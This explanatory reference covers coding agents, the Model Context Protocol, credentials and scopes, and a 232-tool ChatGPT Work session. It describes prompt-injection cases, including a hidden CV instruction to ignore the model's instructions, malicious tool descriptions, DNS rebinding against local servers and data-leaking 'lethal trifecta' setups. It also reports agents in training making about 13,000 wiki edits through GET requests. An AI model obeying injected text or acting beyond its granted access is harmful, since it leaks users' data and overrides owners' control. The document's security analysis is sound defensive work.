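# The Model Context Protocol and the Widening Reach of Coding Agents

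## Coding agents, connectors and what "bounded" means

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read and edit source code, run commands, and keep working until it finishes a task. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. Programmers first used such agents to help with work on one repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services. Through MCP and similar connections, a single agent can now also read and change tickets, cloud servers, websites, mail and business records.

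It is debatable whether this changes what kind of thing a coding agent is. On one view, it is still a *bounded assistant*: somebody fixes its task, systems and permissions in advance, and the agent cannot widen them. On the other, it has become a *general-purpose operator* that can read and change many unrelated systems and complete varied work across them. An agent can also fall somewhere between the two, and judging where requires understanding the underlying mechanism, which is fairly simple.

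### The loop

The language model in a coding agent can only produce text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness runs the model in a loop. The harness first sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. A *tool* is a function the model can call to read from or change something outside itself, and each entry in the list gives the tool's name, description and parameters. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

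Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first requests a shell command that runs the tests; the harness runs it and returns three failures. Next the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. It then requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. Finally, it tells the user that it has fixed the bug, and since that reply contains no tool call, the loop ends. The model chose each step from the results of the one before, without the user specifying any commands.

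All of this accumulates in the *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at once. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, with one context window and one set of tools and permissions. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost. A user's instruction to "touch nothing outside this file" is also text in the window, so it can be lost in this way. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request.

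The harness imposes another kind of limit. The model requests tool calls, but the user decides which may run, and can approve some kinds in advance, block others and review the rest before they run. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Connectors, credentials and injected instructions

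*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. The study also separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that can only transfer a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained environment such as a browser or a command line. The shell that ran the tests on auth.ts is a general-purpose action tool by this sorting, so even a simple coding agent starts with one of the broadest kinds of tool.

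A *connector* is any packaged link between an agent and an outside service. The most common kind is an MCP server, a small program that offers tools for one service. Bolin's sample tool list for Codex contains the shell, a planning tool, a web search and a weather forecast from an MCP server that the user has added. The model receives all four in one list, but Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can touch, covers only the shell. Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

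Most services also require proof of who is calling. A *credential* is a key, password or access token that lets its bearer act on a service with a given account's rights, and the *scope* of an access token is the list of actions it permits. One token might allow its bearer to read a single repository, another to delete any repository an organisation owns. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool if the user supplies the Google login, or through a code-execution tool if the user supplies API tokens. A list of a session's connectors can therefore omit some of the ways it can reach a service, since a session with a command line and a stored token can still open the Drive after the Drive connector is removed.

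*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs with a language model. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate them, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack. He prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick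 into using its own.

The damage an attack can do therefore depends on the agent's tools. David C says the designer should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to everything the model can call. According to Stein, exposure requires the agent to encounter manipulative text, which is more likely on the open web or with general-purpose tools, and to have a tool that can carry out the instruction. A mail connector could meet both conditions, since strangers write incoming messages and the agent can send messages out.

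### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

Stein distinguishes three properties of agents that people tend to conflate when they call an agent "more autonomous" because it can do more things or harder things. *Autonomy* is the ability to fulfil tasks without outside direction, and it depends on how the system is configured. *Goal complexity* is the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period by breaking it into steps and revising the plan, and it depends on the model, its memory and its context window. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take, and it depends on the agent's tools.

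Decent evidence suggests that an agent's autonomy can change independently of its model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on Claude Code usage records, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the whole cause. These are one company's figures about its own product, and fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, since experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

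At the time of that study, Claude Code asked before each action by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal sessions in later versions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. A software update therefore raised the starting level of autonomy without adding a new tool.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes the same distinction between autonomy and action space in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), using a software engineering agent as the example. One version of the agent can search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but cannot write to files or reach external systems, so it has considerable autonomy and a small action space. Another version can browse the web and modify files but needs human approval for every step, so it has less autonomy and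 a larger action space. IMDA's definition of action space is a little better than Stein's here because it includes the permissions on an agent's tools as well as the tools themselves. An agent using a repository tool with a read-only token has a much smaller action space than one using the same tool with an administrator's token.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy. Generality is the breadth of tasks an agent handles well, and efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Agents that score the same on one dimension can differ widely on another. AlphaGo, which can only play the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy, the same as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A Waymo self-driving car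 scores higher than Sonnet on autonomy (4 against 3) but lower on generality (2 against 3). The paper also observes that a single underlying model can have hugely different profiles depending on its environment and tools, which is the possibility that connectors raise.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based the scores on their own judgement, and they present the efficacy levels as heuristics. The levels also have a gap that matters for connectors. They sort environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and those where a human stands between the agent and the world. A company's live customer database fits none of these, because an agent can delete real records through an API without a human in between and without moving anything physical. The agent's action space, including its permissions, describes this case more precisely.

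### Three senses of "bounded"

Someone who calls a coding agent "bounded" may mean that its task is small or that its permissions are narrow. Or they may just be repeating what the vendor says the product is for.

Suppose, in the failing-test example, that the developer's machine still holds a token from an earlier job that gives access to every repository in the organisation. The task is small, but the permissions cover the whole organisation, because a shell command that the model requests can run with the developer's rights and use the token. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Nothing in the basic loop compares the scope of a call with the scope of the request. A reviewing classifier may stop a call that looks dangerous, but it doesn't narrow the token's scope.

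The opposite combination, an open-ended task with very narrow permissions, is just as easy to build. Anthropic gives "improve this codebase" as an example of an open-ended prompt on which an agent can run for a long time. That agent could run in a sealed container with no network and no credentials.

Product descriptions are the weakest guide of the three. Anthropic describes Claude Code as an assistant that excels at coding but can also help with anything the user can do from the command line, including research. OpenAI presents Codex as a maker of reliable software changes, yet its sample tool list includes a weather forecast. Such descriptions cover what most customers do with a product but don't limit what a session can involve.

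Giving an agent a small task offers some protection, since agents mostly do what people ask of them. On Anthropic's public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. (Claude classified each call separately, and Anthropic could not see the customers' wider systems.) But this protection depends on the model reading the request correctly, so it fails in the cases people worry about most, when the model misunderstands the task or follows an injected instruction. A limit on permissions still holds in those cases if something outside the model enforces it. Such a limit matters more once the work leaves the repository. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cannot cover actions on databases, APIs or deployments.

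### Four questions

"Bounded" therefore covers several separate facts about a session. This reference uses four questions of its own to distinguish them in every later case. None of the questions is about autonomy, because a user can change it mid-session with a keystroke and, although it affects whether anyone catches a bad call in time, it barely changes which calls are possible.

*Reach* is the set of systems the session can read or change. Reading and changing need to be considered separately, because an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it but may still leak what it finds. The session on auth.ts can reach the project's files and whatever the shell and any stored credentials open up, which may be far more than the files themselves.

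*Authority* refers to whose permissions the session uses. An agent may use the developer's own account or a separate one that an administrator has set up with fewer rights. Using the developer's account makes David C's confusable deputy a practical worry, because an agent that reads a stranger's comment may have all of the developer's rights, even though the stranger has almost none in the organisation.

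*Extension* is whether the session can gain access that nobody gave it at the start. The definition of a bounded assistant depends on the answer. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. An agent with a shell may be able to install new software or find a token in a forgotten file. It can also ask a person for access. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons the agent stopped on its own. The cases have to record whether a person knowingly widened the session by granting such a request or the agent widened it alone.

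*Competence* is how much work across systems the session finishes. It comes closest to goal complexity, but is measured by completed work rather than the length of a plan. Access is very weak evidence of competence. An agent that holds credentials for a dozen services but fails every job involving two of them is not a general-purpose operator, though it could do a lot of harm.

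## The Model Context Protocol, from a tool list to a completed call

Before November 2024, a developer who wanted a language model to use an outside service usually had to write a connection specific to that application and service. Connecting ten applications to fifty services this way would take 500 integrations. If all of them adopt one shared protocol, 60 implementations are enough to let any of the applications use any of the services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, argued at a developer conference in New York that people adopted it because the repeated integration work was miserable, not because the protocol was exceptional.

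OpenAI had already dealt with parts of the problem in 2023. Its ChatGPT plugins let ChatGPT call an outside company's web service, using a description the company published, but a plugin worked only inside ChatGPT. Function calling, which OpenAI added to its developer interface the same year, gave programmers a standard way to describe functions to a model and get back a structured request to run one, but they still had to write the code behind each function. MCP keeps the idea of function calling and standardises the exchange between the application and the service.

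A shared protocol lets a user connect an agent to a service that the agent's maker has never heard of. When every integration was custom work, a programmer had to write code for each new service.

### One call, step by step

The *host* is the application the user runs, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. The *server* is the program that offers tools for one service. Inside the host, each *client* handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client to connect to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another to connect to a server for the local filesystem.

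Suppose a developer has connected an MCP server for the company's ticket system and asks a coding agent to fix the bug in ticket AUTH-42. The host starts the server program, or contacts it over the network, and requests its list of tools. Each entry in the list includes a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the tool's parameters. One entry might have the name get_ticket, the description "Fetches a ticket's text and comments," and a schema that requires a ticket number.

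The host combines the entries from all its servers with its own built-in tools and gives them to the model, although some hosts now hold entries back until the model searches for them. Two servers may both offer a tool named "search". *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs this exchange, recommends that the host distinguish between them, for instance with a prefix. The model relies almost entirely on the tools' descriptions to choose between them. The server's author writes these descriptions, so a dishonest author could use them for prompt injection.

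The model now replies with a call to get_ticket. The host decides whether the user has to approve it and passes it to the right client, which sends the server a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "AUTH-42" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
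      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The model chooses only the tool's name and the arguments. The client adds the rest, including an id that matches the reply to the request and a "_meta" block with the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features it supports. ("Elicitation" means the client can put a server's questions to the user.) The server looks up the ticket and returns its text. The host treats that text like the output of a shell command, and the loop continues.

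If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. If an argument is invalid, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future. The model can read the explanation and try again, so an agent often recovers from its own mistakes without human help.

The message above contains only a ticket number and none of the conversation. But the model writes the arguments, and the format doesn't stop it from putting the contents of a private file into a search query. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The tool's result can also be dangerous, because the ticket may include comments from strangers, which enter the context window with everything else.

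Servers can also offer *resources*, which are data for the host to load, and *prompts*, which are reusable templates, but only tools let a model act.

As Bolin noted, a server can change its tools during a conversation. It can then notify the client, and the host fetches the new list for the model. Under the July 2026 specification, the list may change over time and may depend on the scopes of the caller's token, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. On a server that follows this rule, a model can't unlock more tools by calling one it already has. The server's operator can still add tools at any time, so a user who connects a server with three tools may later have one with thirty. The rule may conflict with the maintainers' August roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (2026), in which they want servers to show a few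 tools at first and reveal more as the conversation narrows.

### Local and remote servers

A *local* server is a program that the host launches on the user's computer, and they exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. A *remote* server runs elsewhere, usually on the service's machines, and the client reaches it with web requests. The filesystem server in the Visual Studio Code example is local, and Sentry's is remote. A local server typically serves one client, while a remote server typically serves many.

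Local and remote servers differ a lot in authority. Like most programs a user starts, a local server normally runs with the rights of the user's account. A server that offers only a tool for searching notes may therefore be able to read the user's passwords and keys, unless the user confines it in a sandbox. Its tool list defines what the model can request but doesn't limit what the server's own code can do. A remote server can't read the user's disk this way and gets only what the client sends it. Its authority over the user's data comes from a credential, usually a token that the user grants by logging in, and a token with wide scopes may expose more data than a laptop holds.

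Outsiders can sometimes also reach a server on the user's own machine. At the New York conference, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh demonstrated an old attack called DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website uses the visitor's browser to send tool calls to MCP servers on the visitor's machine. The attack takes about three seconds in Chrome. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that his tool worked against Google's Database Toolbox and Docker's MCP gateway, among others, even though Docker had publicly claimed that its gateway was safe. A server can block the attack by checking which website a request comes from, but in April 2026 many of the software development kits (SDKs) that programmers use to build servers did not do this by default.

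### Five revisions in twenty months

The project names each revision of the specification by its date, starting with 5 November 2024. The second revision, of 26 March 2025, introduced tool annotations, which are labels that describe how a tool behaves. A March 2026 post explains them in detail (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision of 18 June 2025 focused on structured tool results, elicitation, and authorization through OAuth, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025). It also dropped support for sending requests in batches, which the maintainers had added one revision earlier. The revision of 25 November 2025 formalized the project's governance.

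The fifth revision, of 28 July 2026, is the largest since launch, and parts of it are incompatible with earlier versions. Previously, a client had to complete a handshake before using a remote server. The server could respond with a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. A service that ran on many machines had to keep sending each client to the same machine or share session records among them. The May 2026 release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) replaced this with requests that each carry everything the server needs to process them, as in the message above, so any machine can answer any request. The final text keeps that design. A client can make a separate call to learn a server's features in advance, but doesn't have to.

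"Session" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. The abolished MCP session was a record of one client's dealings with one server. An agent's session belongs to the host, and the revision does not change it. A server now receives isolated requests while the host still collects all the results, so no single server can assess what the agent is doing across the whole session.

Some services still have to keep information between calls. In the specification's shopping basket example, the model calls create_basket, the server returns an identifier such as bsk_a1b2c3, and the model passes that identifier as an argument when it calls add_item. The identifier is called an *explicit handle*, and the protocol treats it as ordinary text. The same method works for an open browser or a half-finished database transaction. The maintainers report that handles work better than hidden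 session records, because a handle is visible to the model and can be passed from one tool to another, but they offer no measurements.

Handles probably have drawbacks as well. A handle sits in the context window, so the host may lose it when summarising the older part of a long session. The model could also send it to the wrong server, either by mistake or because it was manipulated. The specification recommends treating a handle as a name and checking the caller's rights on every call. On a server without logins, having the handle is the only proof of access, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

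The revision also changes how a server asks for input during a call. The server now returns a result with the type "input_required" and its questions, such as whether to delete three files, instead of holding a connection open. (The release candidate's example spelled this "inputRequired", so code copied from it in May could fail.) The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with the answers attached. A server may ask the user questions only while it is working on a request from the client.

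Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this to confirm the price of a new project before creating it, or to check before running a query that would delete data. Its head of product says in the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026) that such questions were hard to support before because Supabase's server kept no session records. The questions help prevent mistakes, but an answer is only weak evidence that a person approved the action. The server receives the answer as data from the client, and nothing in the message shows whether a person gave it or the host filled it in automatically.

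Features that not every client needs now go into *extensions*, which have their own version numbers and work only if both the client and server support them. One, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays inside the conversation. Another, Tasks, is for slow jobs. The server immediately returns a handle, which the client uses to check for the result later. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, points out that a client can store this handle and resume checking after a crash. Work an agent has started may therefore continue after its session ends, so closing the session isn't a reliable way to stop it.

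The maintainers have not published a revision since July. In November 2026 they moved to two revisions a year, and the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

### Roots and file boundaries

The first revision already included *roots*, which looked like a limit on reach. Roots were a list of folders that a client sent to show a server where to work. When a user opened a project, the host could send that project's folder as a root, and update the list when the user opened another.

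The protocol never enforced this boundary. From the first revision onwards, the specification stated only that servers "SHOULD" respect it, which is a recommendation and not an obligation. A guide to client features from the Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that the specification uses this wording because servers run code the client cannot control. The guide calls roots a coordination mechanism and "not a security boundary", useful for preventing accidents with well-behaved servers, and leaves enforcement to file permissions and sandboxes. Some servers, including the project's own filesystem server, did keep to their roots because their developers chose to.

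The July 2026 revision deprecates Roots, so existing programs can keep using them but new ones should not adopt them. In their proposal, the protocol's maintainers cite low adoption and vague meaning, and note that Roots reveal information about the user's folders to servers. The project's new policy requires at least twelve months before removal, and the register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) allows removal only in a revision dated 28 July 2027 or later. On the six-month schedule, the first such revision would be due in September 2027.

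The deprecation removes very little protection, since a server with the user's account rights could always read outside its roots. The suggested replacements offer different protection. A person can set a server's permitted folders in its configuration, and a server that respects this setting can then refuse access to everything else. A programmer can also let each call name its folder in an argument, but the model writes the arguments, so the agent's access has no boundary unless the server or the operating system checks the folder.

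### Adoption and governance

Large competitors of Anthropic joined early. GitHub says Microsoft, OpenAI and its own staff were among those contributing within weeks of the launch. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025), published on 9 December 2025, lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that could act as clients. By April 2026, OpenAI's kit for building agents included MCP as a dependency. At the July release, a Google Cloud engineer wrote that the company would use the new features across its developer tools, and a Microsoft vice-president called the protocol foundational to Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. OpenAI's dependency is stronger evidence of adoption than these two endorsements in a launch announcement, because removing it would take real work.

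In the same December post, Soria Parra announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation had 170 member organisations by April 2026. The core maintainers, who decide what goes into the specification, include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft. Anthropic still has considerable influence. The two lead maintainers in August 2026 were Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and pages from earlier that year list both as working for Anthropic.

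The most familiar usage figures, 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers, also come from the December 2025 post, although many later articles date them to March 2026. Soria Parra reported more than 110 million downloads in April. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, and the maintainers put it close to half a billion. If these counts are comparable, most of the growth happened in under four months.

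But downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and anyone who installs OpenAI's agent kit also downloads MCP, even if they never connect a server. There is also no clear newer count of servers. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 in July, but it includes only servers Anthropic has accepted, and no public count can include servers inside companies. Soria Parra thinks the internal servers matter most, because they connect models to sales records, tickets and company wikis.

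Figures from individual companies come closer to showing what agents do with these connections. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services and built a system that automatically turns their interfaces into MCP tools, with a language model writing the descriptions. It reports over 60,000 agent runs a week. Both companies gave their figures at or for an MCP event, and neither figure measures how often the agents completed their tasks. Still, Uber's case is good evidence that a company can connect an agent to thousands of systems without writing each connector by hand.

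### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP standardises each connection separately. Much of the danger depends on which connections a session combines, which the host's maker, the user and the user's employer decide. The programmer Simon Willison calls three capabilities together the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it away. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server for the calendar and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

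A coding agent has a shell before anyone connects a server to it. In their post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers accept that a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether or not MCP supplied the shell. They say that MCP makes such attacks easier to assemble, because users routinely combine tools from several servers, and conclude that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". This seems right, and it suggests that the common habit of vetting connectors one at a time is inadequate, because a tool that searches mail can be harmless in one session and leak secrets in another.

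The labels added in March 2025 only partly help a host. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside parties. A host may then skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a label is missing, the host should assume the worst. But a dishonest server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, so clients must distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust. A label on one tool also can't describe what that tool makes possible when combined with another. In March 2026, the maintainers found that most clients trusted any server once it was installed, and that none displayed the labels when asking for approval.

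The protocol also does not require hosts to ask a person before running a tool call. Under the July 2026 text, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a call, but this is again a recommendation, and the specification does not prescribe how to involve the user. A host that runs every call without showing it to the user can still comply with MCP. According to the maintainers, people who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies that adopt MCP want richer labels to base their rules on.

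A draft extension for transferring files, which the maintainers described in November 2026, deals with the question more directly by requiring the host to get the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, approval depends on the agent's policy, which whoever runs the agent has to write.

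## One work session with 232 tools

The website *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists 232 tool interfaces, in 24 categories, that were available in one session of ChatGPT Work on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT Work is an OpenAI product that uses a coding agent for general office and personal tasks. The site also lists 44 *skills*, which are sets of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task.

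The site belongs to Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) explains in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that he started a fresh session and asked it for a website listing all its tools, with descriptions and arguments copied as exactly as possible. The session wrote the pages and published them with its own website tools.

OpenAI does not publish the product's tool descriptions, so the only evidence for the list is what the model wrote about itself. Willison's post gives 223 tools, six of them from his own MCP servers, while the site gives 232. A machine-written summary of Willison's posts on X attributes the difference to nine orchestration controls, which is plausible. According to the site, the available tools can also change with permissions, connected apps and installed plugins. The count of six MCP tools does match the site, which lists three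 for a fitness database and three for the database of Willison's blog. The categories and rough proportions are probably more reliable than the exact total.

### From coding agent to workspace

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026 and presented it as Claude Code for other kinds of work. In March, Anthropic gave Cowork control of the user's computer so that it could operate programs that have no connector. OpenAI's April update to Codex added desktop control and more than 90 plugins. A ChatGPT plugin can be just an MCP server. Willison's *Adding a custom MCP server to Claude and ChatGPT* shows that a user adds one by entering its web address in a form headed "New Plugin".

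OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July and merged Codex into ChatGPT in mid-July. In the newsletter Every, Kate Lee wrote that "the coding tool became a general-purpose workspace". Several skill descriptions in the inventory still use the name Codex for the agent, and Willison believes that Work sessions count against a subscriber's Codex allowance.

The way the desktop app formerly called Codex works seems to have changed less than its name. Willison found the app's 1.7 GB folder on his Mac. It contains Python, Node.js, git, the PDF software Poppler and the office suite LibreOffice, and the app's skills include instructions for finding and running them. To make a Word document, the agent runs code, turns the pages into images, inspects them and corrects the layout until it looks right. This is the same loop that fixed the failing tests in auth.ts. A coding agent with a shell could already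 do a lot of office work, and OpenAI supplied the software and instructions to make it practical.

Work's desktop version can use local files and apps with the user's permission, and Every reported in a July review that it can operate any app on the machine. The cloud version runs on OpenAI's computers. Willison's inventory comes from the cloud version and has no category for desktop control, so its 232 tools don't represent the widest access that OpenAI offers.

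### What the tools reach

The table sorts the site's 24 categories by what they reach. The grouping is this reference's own, and the shares are rounded.

| What the tools reach | Categories and number of tools | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub 89 | 89 | 38% |
| Mail, calendar and contacts | Gmail 21, Google Calendar 15, Google Contacts 3 | 39 | 17% |
| Websites and stored files | Sites 23, Library 10 | 33 | 14% |
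| The session and its workspace | Runtime and files 8, sub-agents 6, automations 5, plugin management 4, MCP resources 3, JavaScript 2, skills 2, plugins 1 | 31 | 13% |
| Outside information | Zillow 9, web and live data 1 | 10 | 4% |
| Willison's own databases | Fitness 3, SimonWillison.net 3 | 6 | 3% |
| Other features | Pets 11, data analytics 5, safety and family 5, image generation 1, personal context 1, safety and support 1 | 24 | 10% |

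GitHub is still the largest group by far, as one might expect from a product built on a coding agent. But the number of tools is a poor measure of reach, because all 89 GitHub tools work with one service, while the two JavaScript tools can open almost any website.

The list of tools alone did not reveal one of the session's broadest capabilities, control of a full Chrome browser. The only browser-like tool listed was web.run, which searches, opens pages and clicks links. Willison had already watched Work run Chrome, so he asked the session to add the complete text of its skills to the site. According to the control-browser skill, the model writes JavaScript and passes it to one of the two JavaScript tools, and that code operates Chrome. The model can fill in forms this way, and when a site needs a login, the user can take over and type the password without the model seeing it.

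Willison found that code run in Work appears to be able to contact any domain by default, though users can restrict which ones are permitted. Ordinary ChatGPT chats block their code from contacting websites, and Claude's code environment allows access to little beyond two package registries and GitHub.

Sorting the tools by whether they read or change things is harder. Personal context reads, since it searches earlier conversations and similar material. Sites publishes websites, Library can save, update and share files, and the automation tools schedule prompts to run later, so those categories all include tools that change things. The resolve-recipients skill requires the agent to work out who is meant before it sends an email or invitation, and to ask when unsure, so OpenAI evidently expects Work sessions to send messages on the user's behalf.

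A tool meant only to open web pages can still change a badly designed site. Willison recounts that OpenAI gave some agents in training restricted access to the web, apparently assuming that GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, could not change anything. Some old wikis accept edits through GET requests, and in June 2026 the agents made about 13,000 edits to one in roughly a week, mostly to share answers with each other.

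The session presumably acts on Google and GitHub with the rights of the accounts Willison connected, which concentrates a lot of authority in one ChatGPT login. In October 2026 Willison described an attack, found by Parameter Labs, that could leak a signed-in user's private data or take actions on their behalf if they opened a malicious ChatGPT link. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty.

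Work sessions can also affect one another. Each gets its own folder, but the folders persist, and other sessions can open them. Willison had 171 of these folders, and edits made in one running session appeared immediately in the others. A malicious instruction that an agent saves to a file could therefore reach a later session that never visited the page it came from, although Willison does not report this happening. A scheduled prompt can also start new work after the user has stopped paying attention.

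Willison points out that Work has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. He wants OpenAI to explain further how it protects these sessions, and he expects the protection to be the automatic review that Codex already uses.

### The cost of listing every tool

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of words and are unrelated to access tokens. If each of the 232 definitions takes 500 tokens, the list takes 116,000 tokens before any work begins. The harness includes the list with each request, so the definitions occupy that space for the whole session. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper to process, but it doesn't free up room in the context window.

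The figure of 500 is an assumption and may be low. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes five MCP servers whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens, or almost 950 per tool. At that rate, 232 tools would take about 220,000 tokens, more than the 200,000-token window implied by Anthropic's figures. GitHub's 35 tools in that example take about 26,000 tokens, so 89 of the same average size would take about 66,000.

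A long list of tools also leads to mistakes. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

An agent with a shell can save some of these tokens by using command-line programs. In 2025 Willison observed that an agent with GitHub's command-line program, gh, gets all the functionality of GitHub's MCP server for almost no tokens, because leading models already know how to use gh. The 89 GitHub tools may therefore be mostly redundant in a session whose shell has a GitHub credential.

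### Searching for tools on demand

With tool search, the model starts with a small search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses often. The developer still supplies every definition but marks most of them for later loading. When the model needs to use GitHub, it searches for "github", and the system adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context window. The model can then call them as usual.

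In Anthropic's example, a conventional setup with more than 50 tools uses about 77,000 tokens before any work begins. With tool search, the total is about 8,700, including the three to five tools the model has found. (Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though these two figures give 89%.) In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The post doesn't describe the tasks. The newer model gained much less, so current models may benefit mainly from the saved space.

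Tool search adds a step before a call, and because it matches names and descriptions, the model may never find a badly described tool. Anthropic considers tool search less useful when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them.

Codex also has a tool search. OpenClaw's *Dynamic tools*, which documents how a separate agent program adds tools to Codex, says that these tools load through search by default. In Willison's inventory, the personal-context skill also requires the agent to find and load more instructions before it calls the tool. So his session probably did not start with all 232 definitions in the context window. If it didn't, the model had to find some tools before it could list them, which is another reason to treat the total as approximate.

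Skills save space similarly. The 44 skills contain 615,000 characters, or roughly 150,000 tokens at four characters per token. The agent can choose a skill from its short description and load the full text only when a task requires it.

Tool search leaves the session's action space unchanged. The model can still find and use every tool, and it can search for the mail tools as easily when following an injected instruction as when following the user. Tool search also removes a practical limit on how many services one session can have, because adding a service no longer takes up a large part of the context window.

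### Letting the model write code that calls tools

Tool results take up space as well. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which Willison (2025) covered on 4 November 2025, gives the example of a user who wants a meeting transcript copied from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the model reads the whole transcript into its context window and then has to write it out again as an argument to the Salesforce tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying errors.

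The alternative is to present the tools as functions in a programming language and let the model write a short program, along these lines:

```python
transcript = drive.get_document("abc123")
salesforce.update_record("lead-17", notes=transcript)
```

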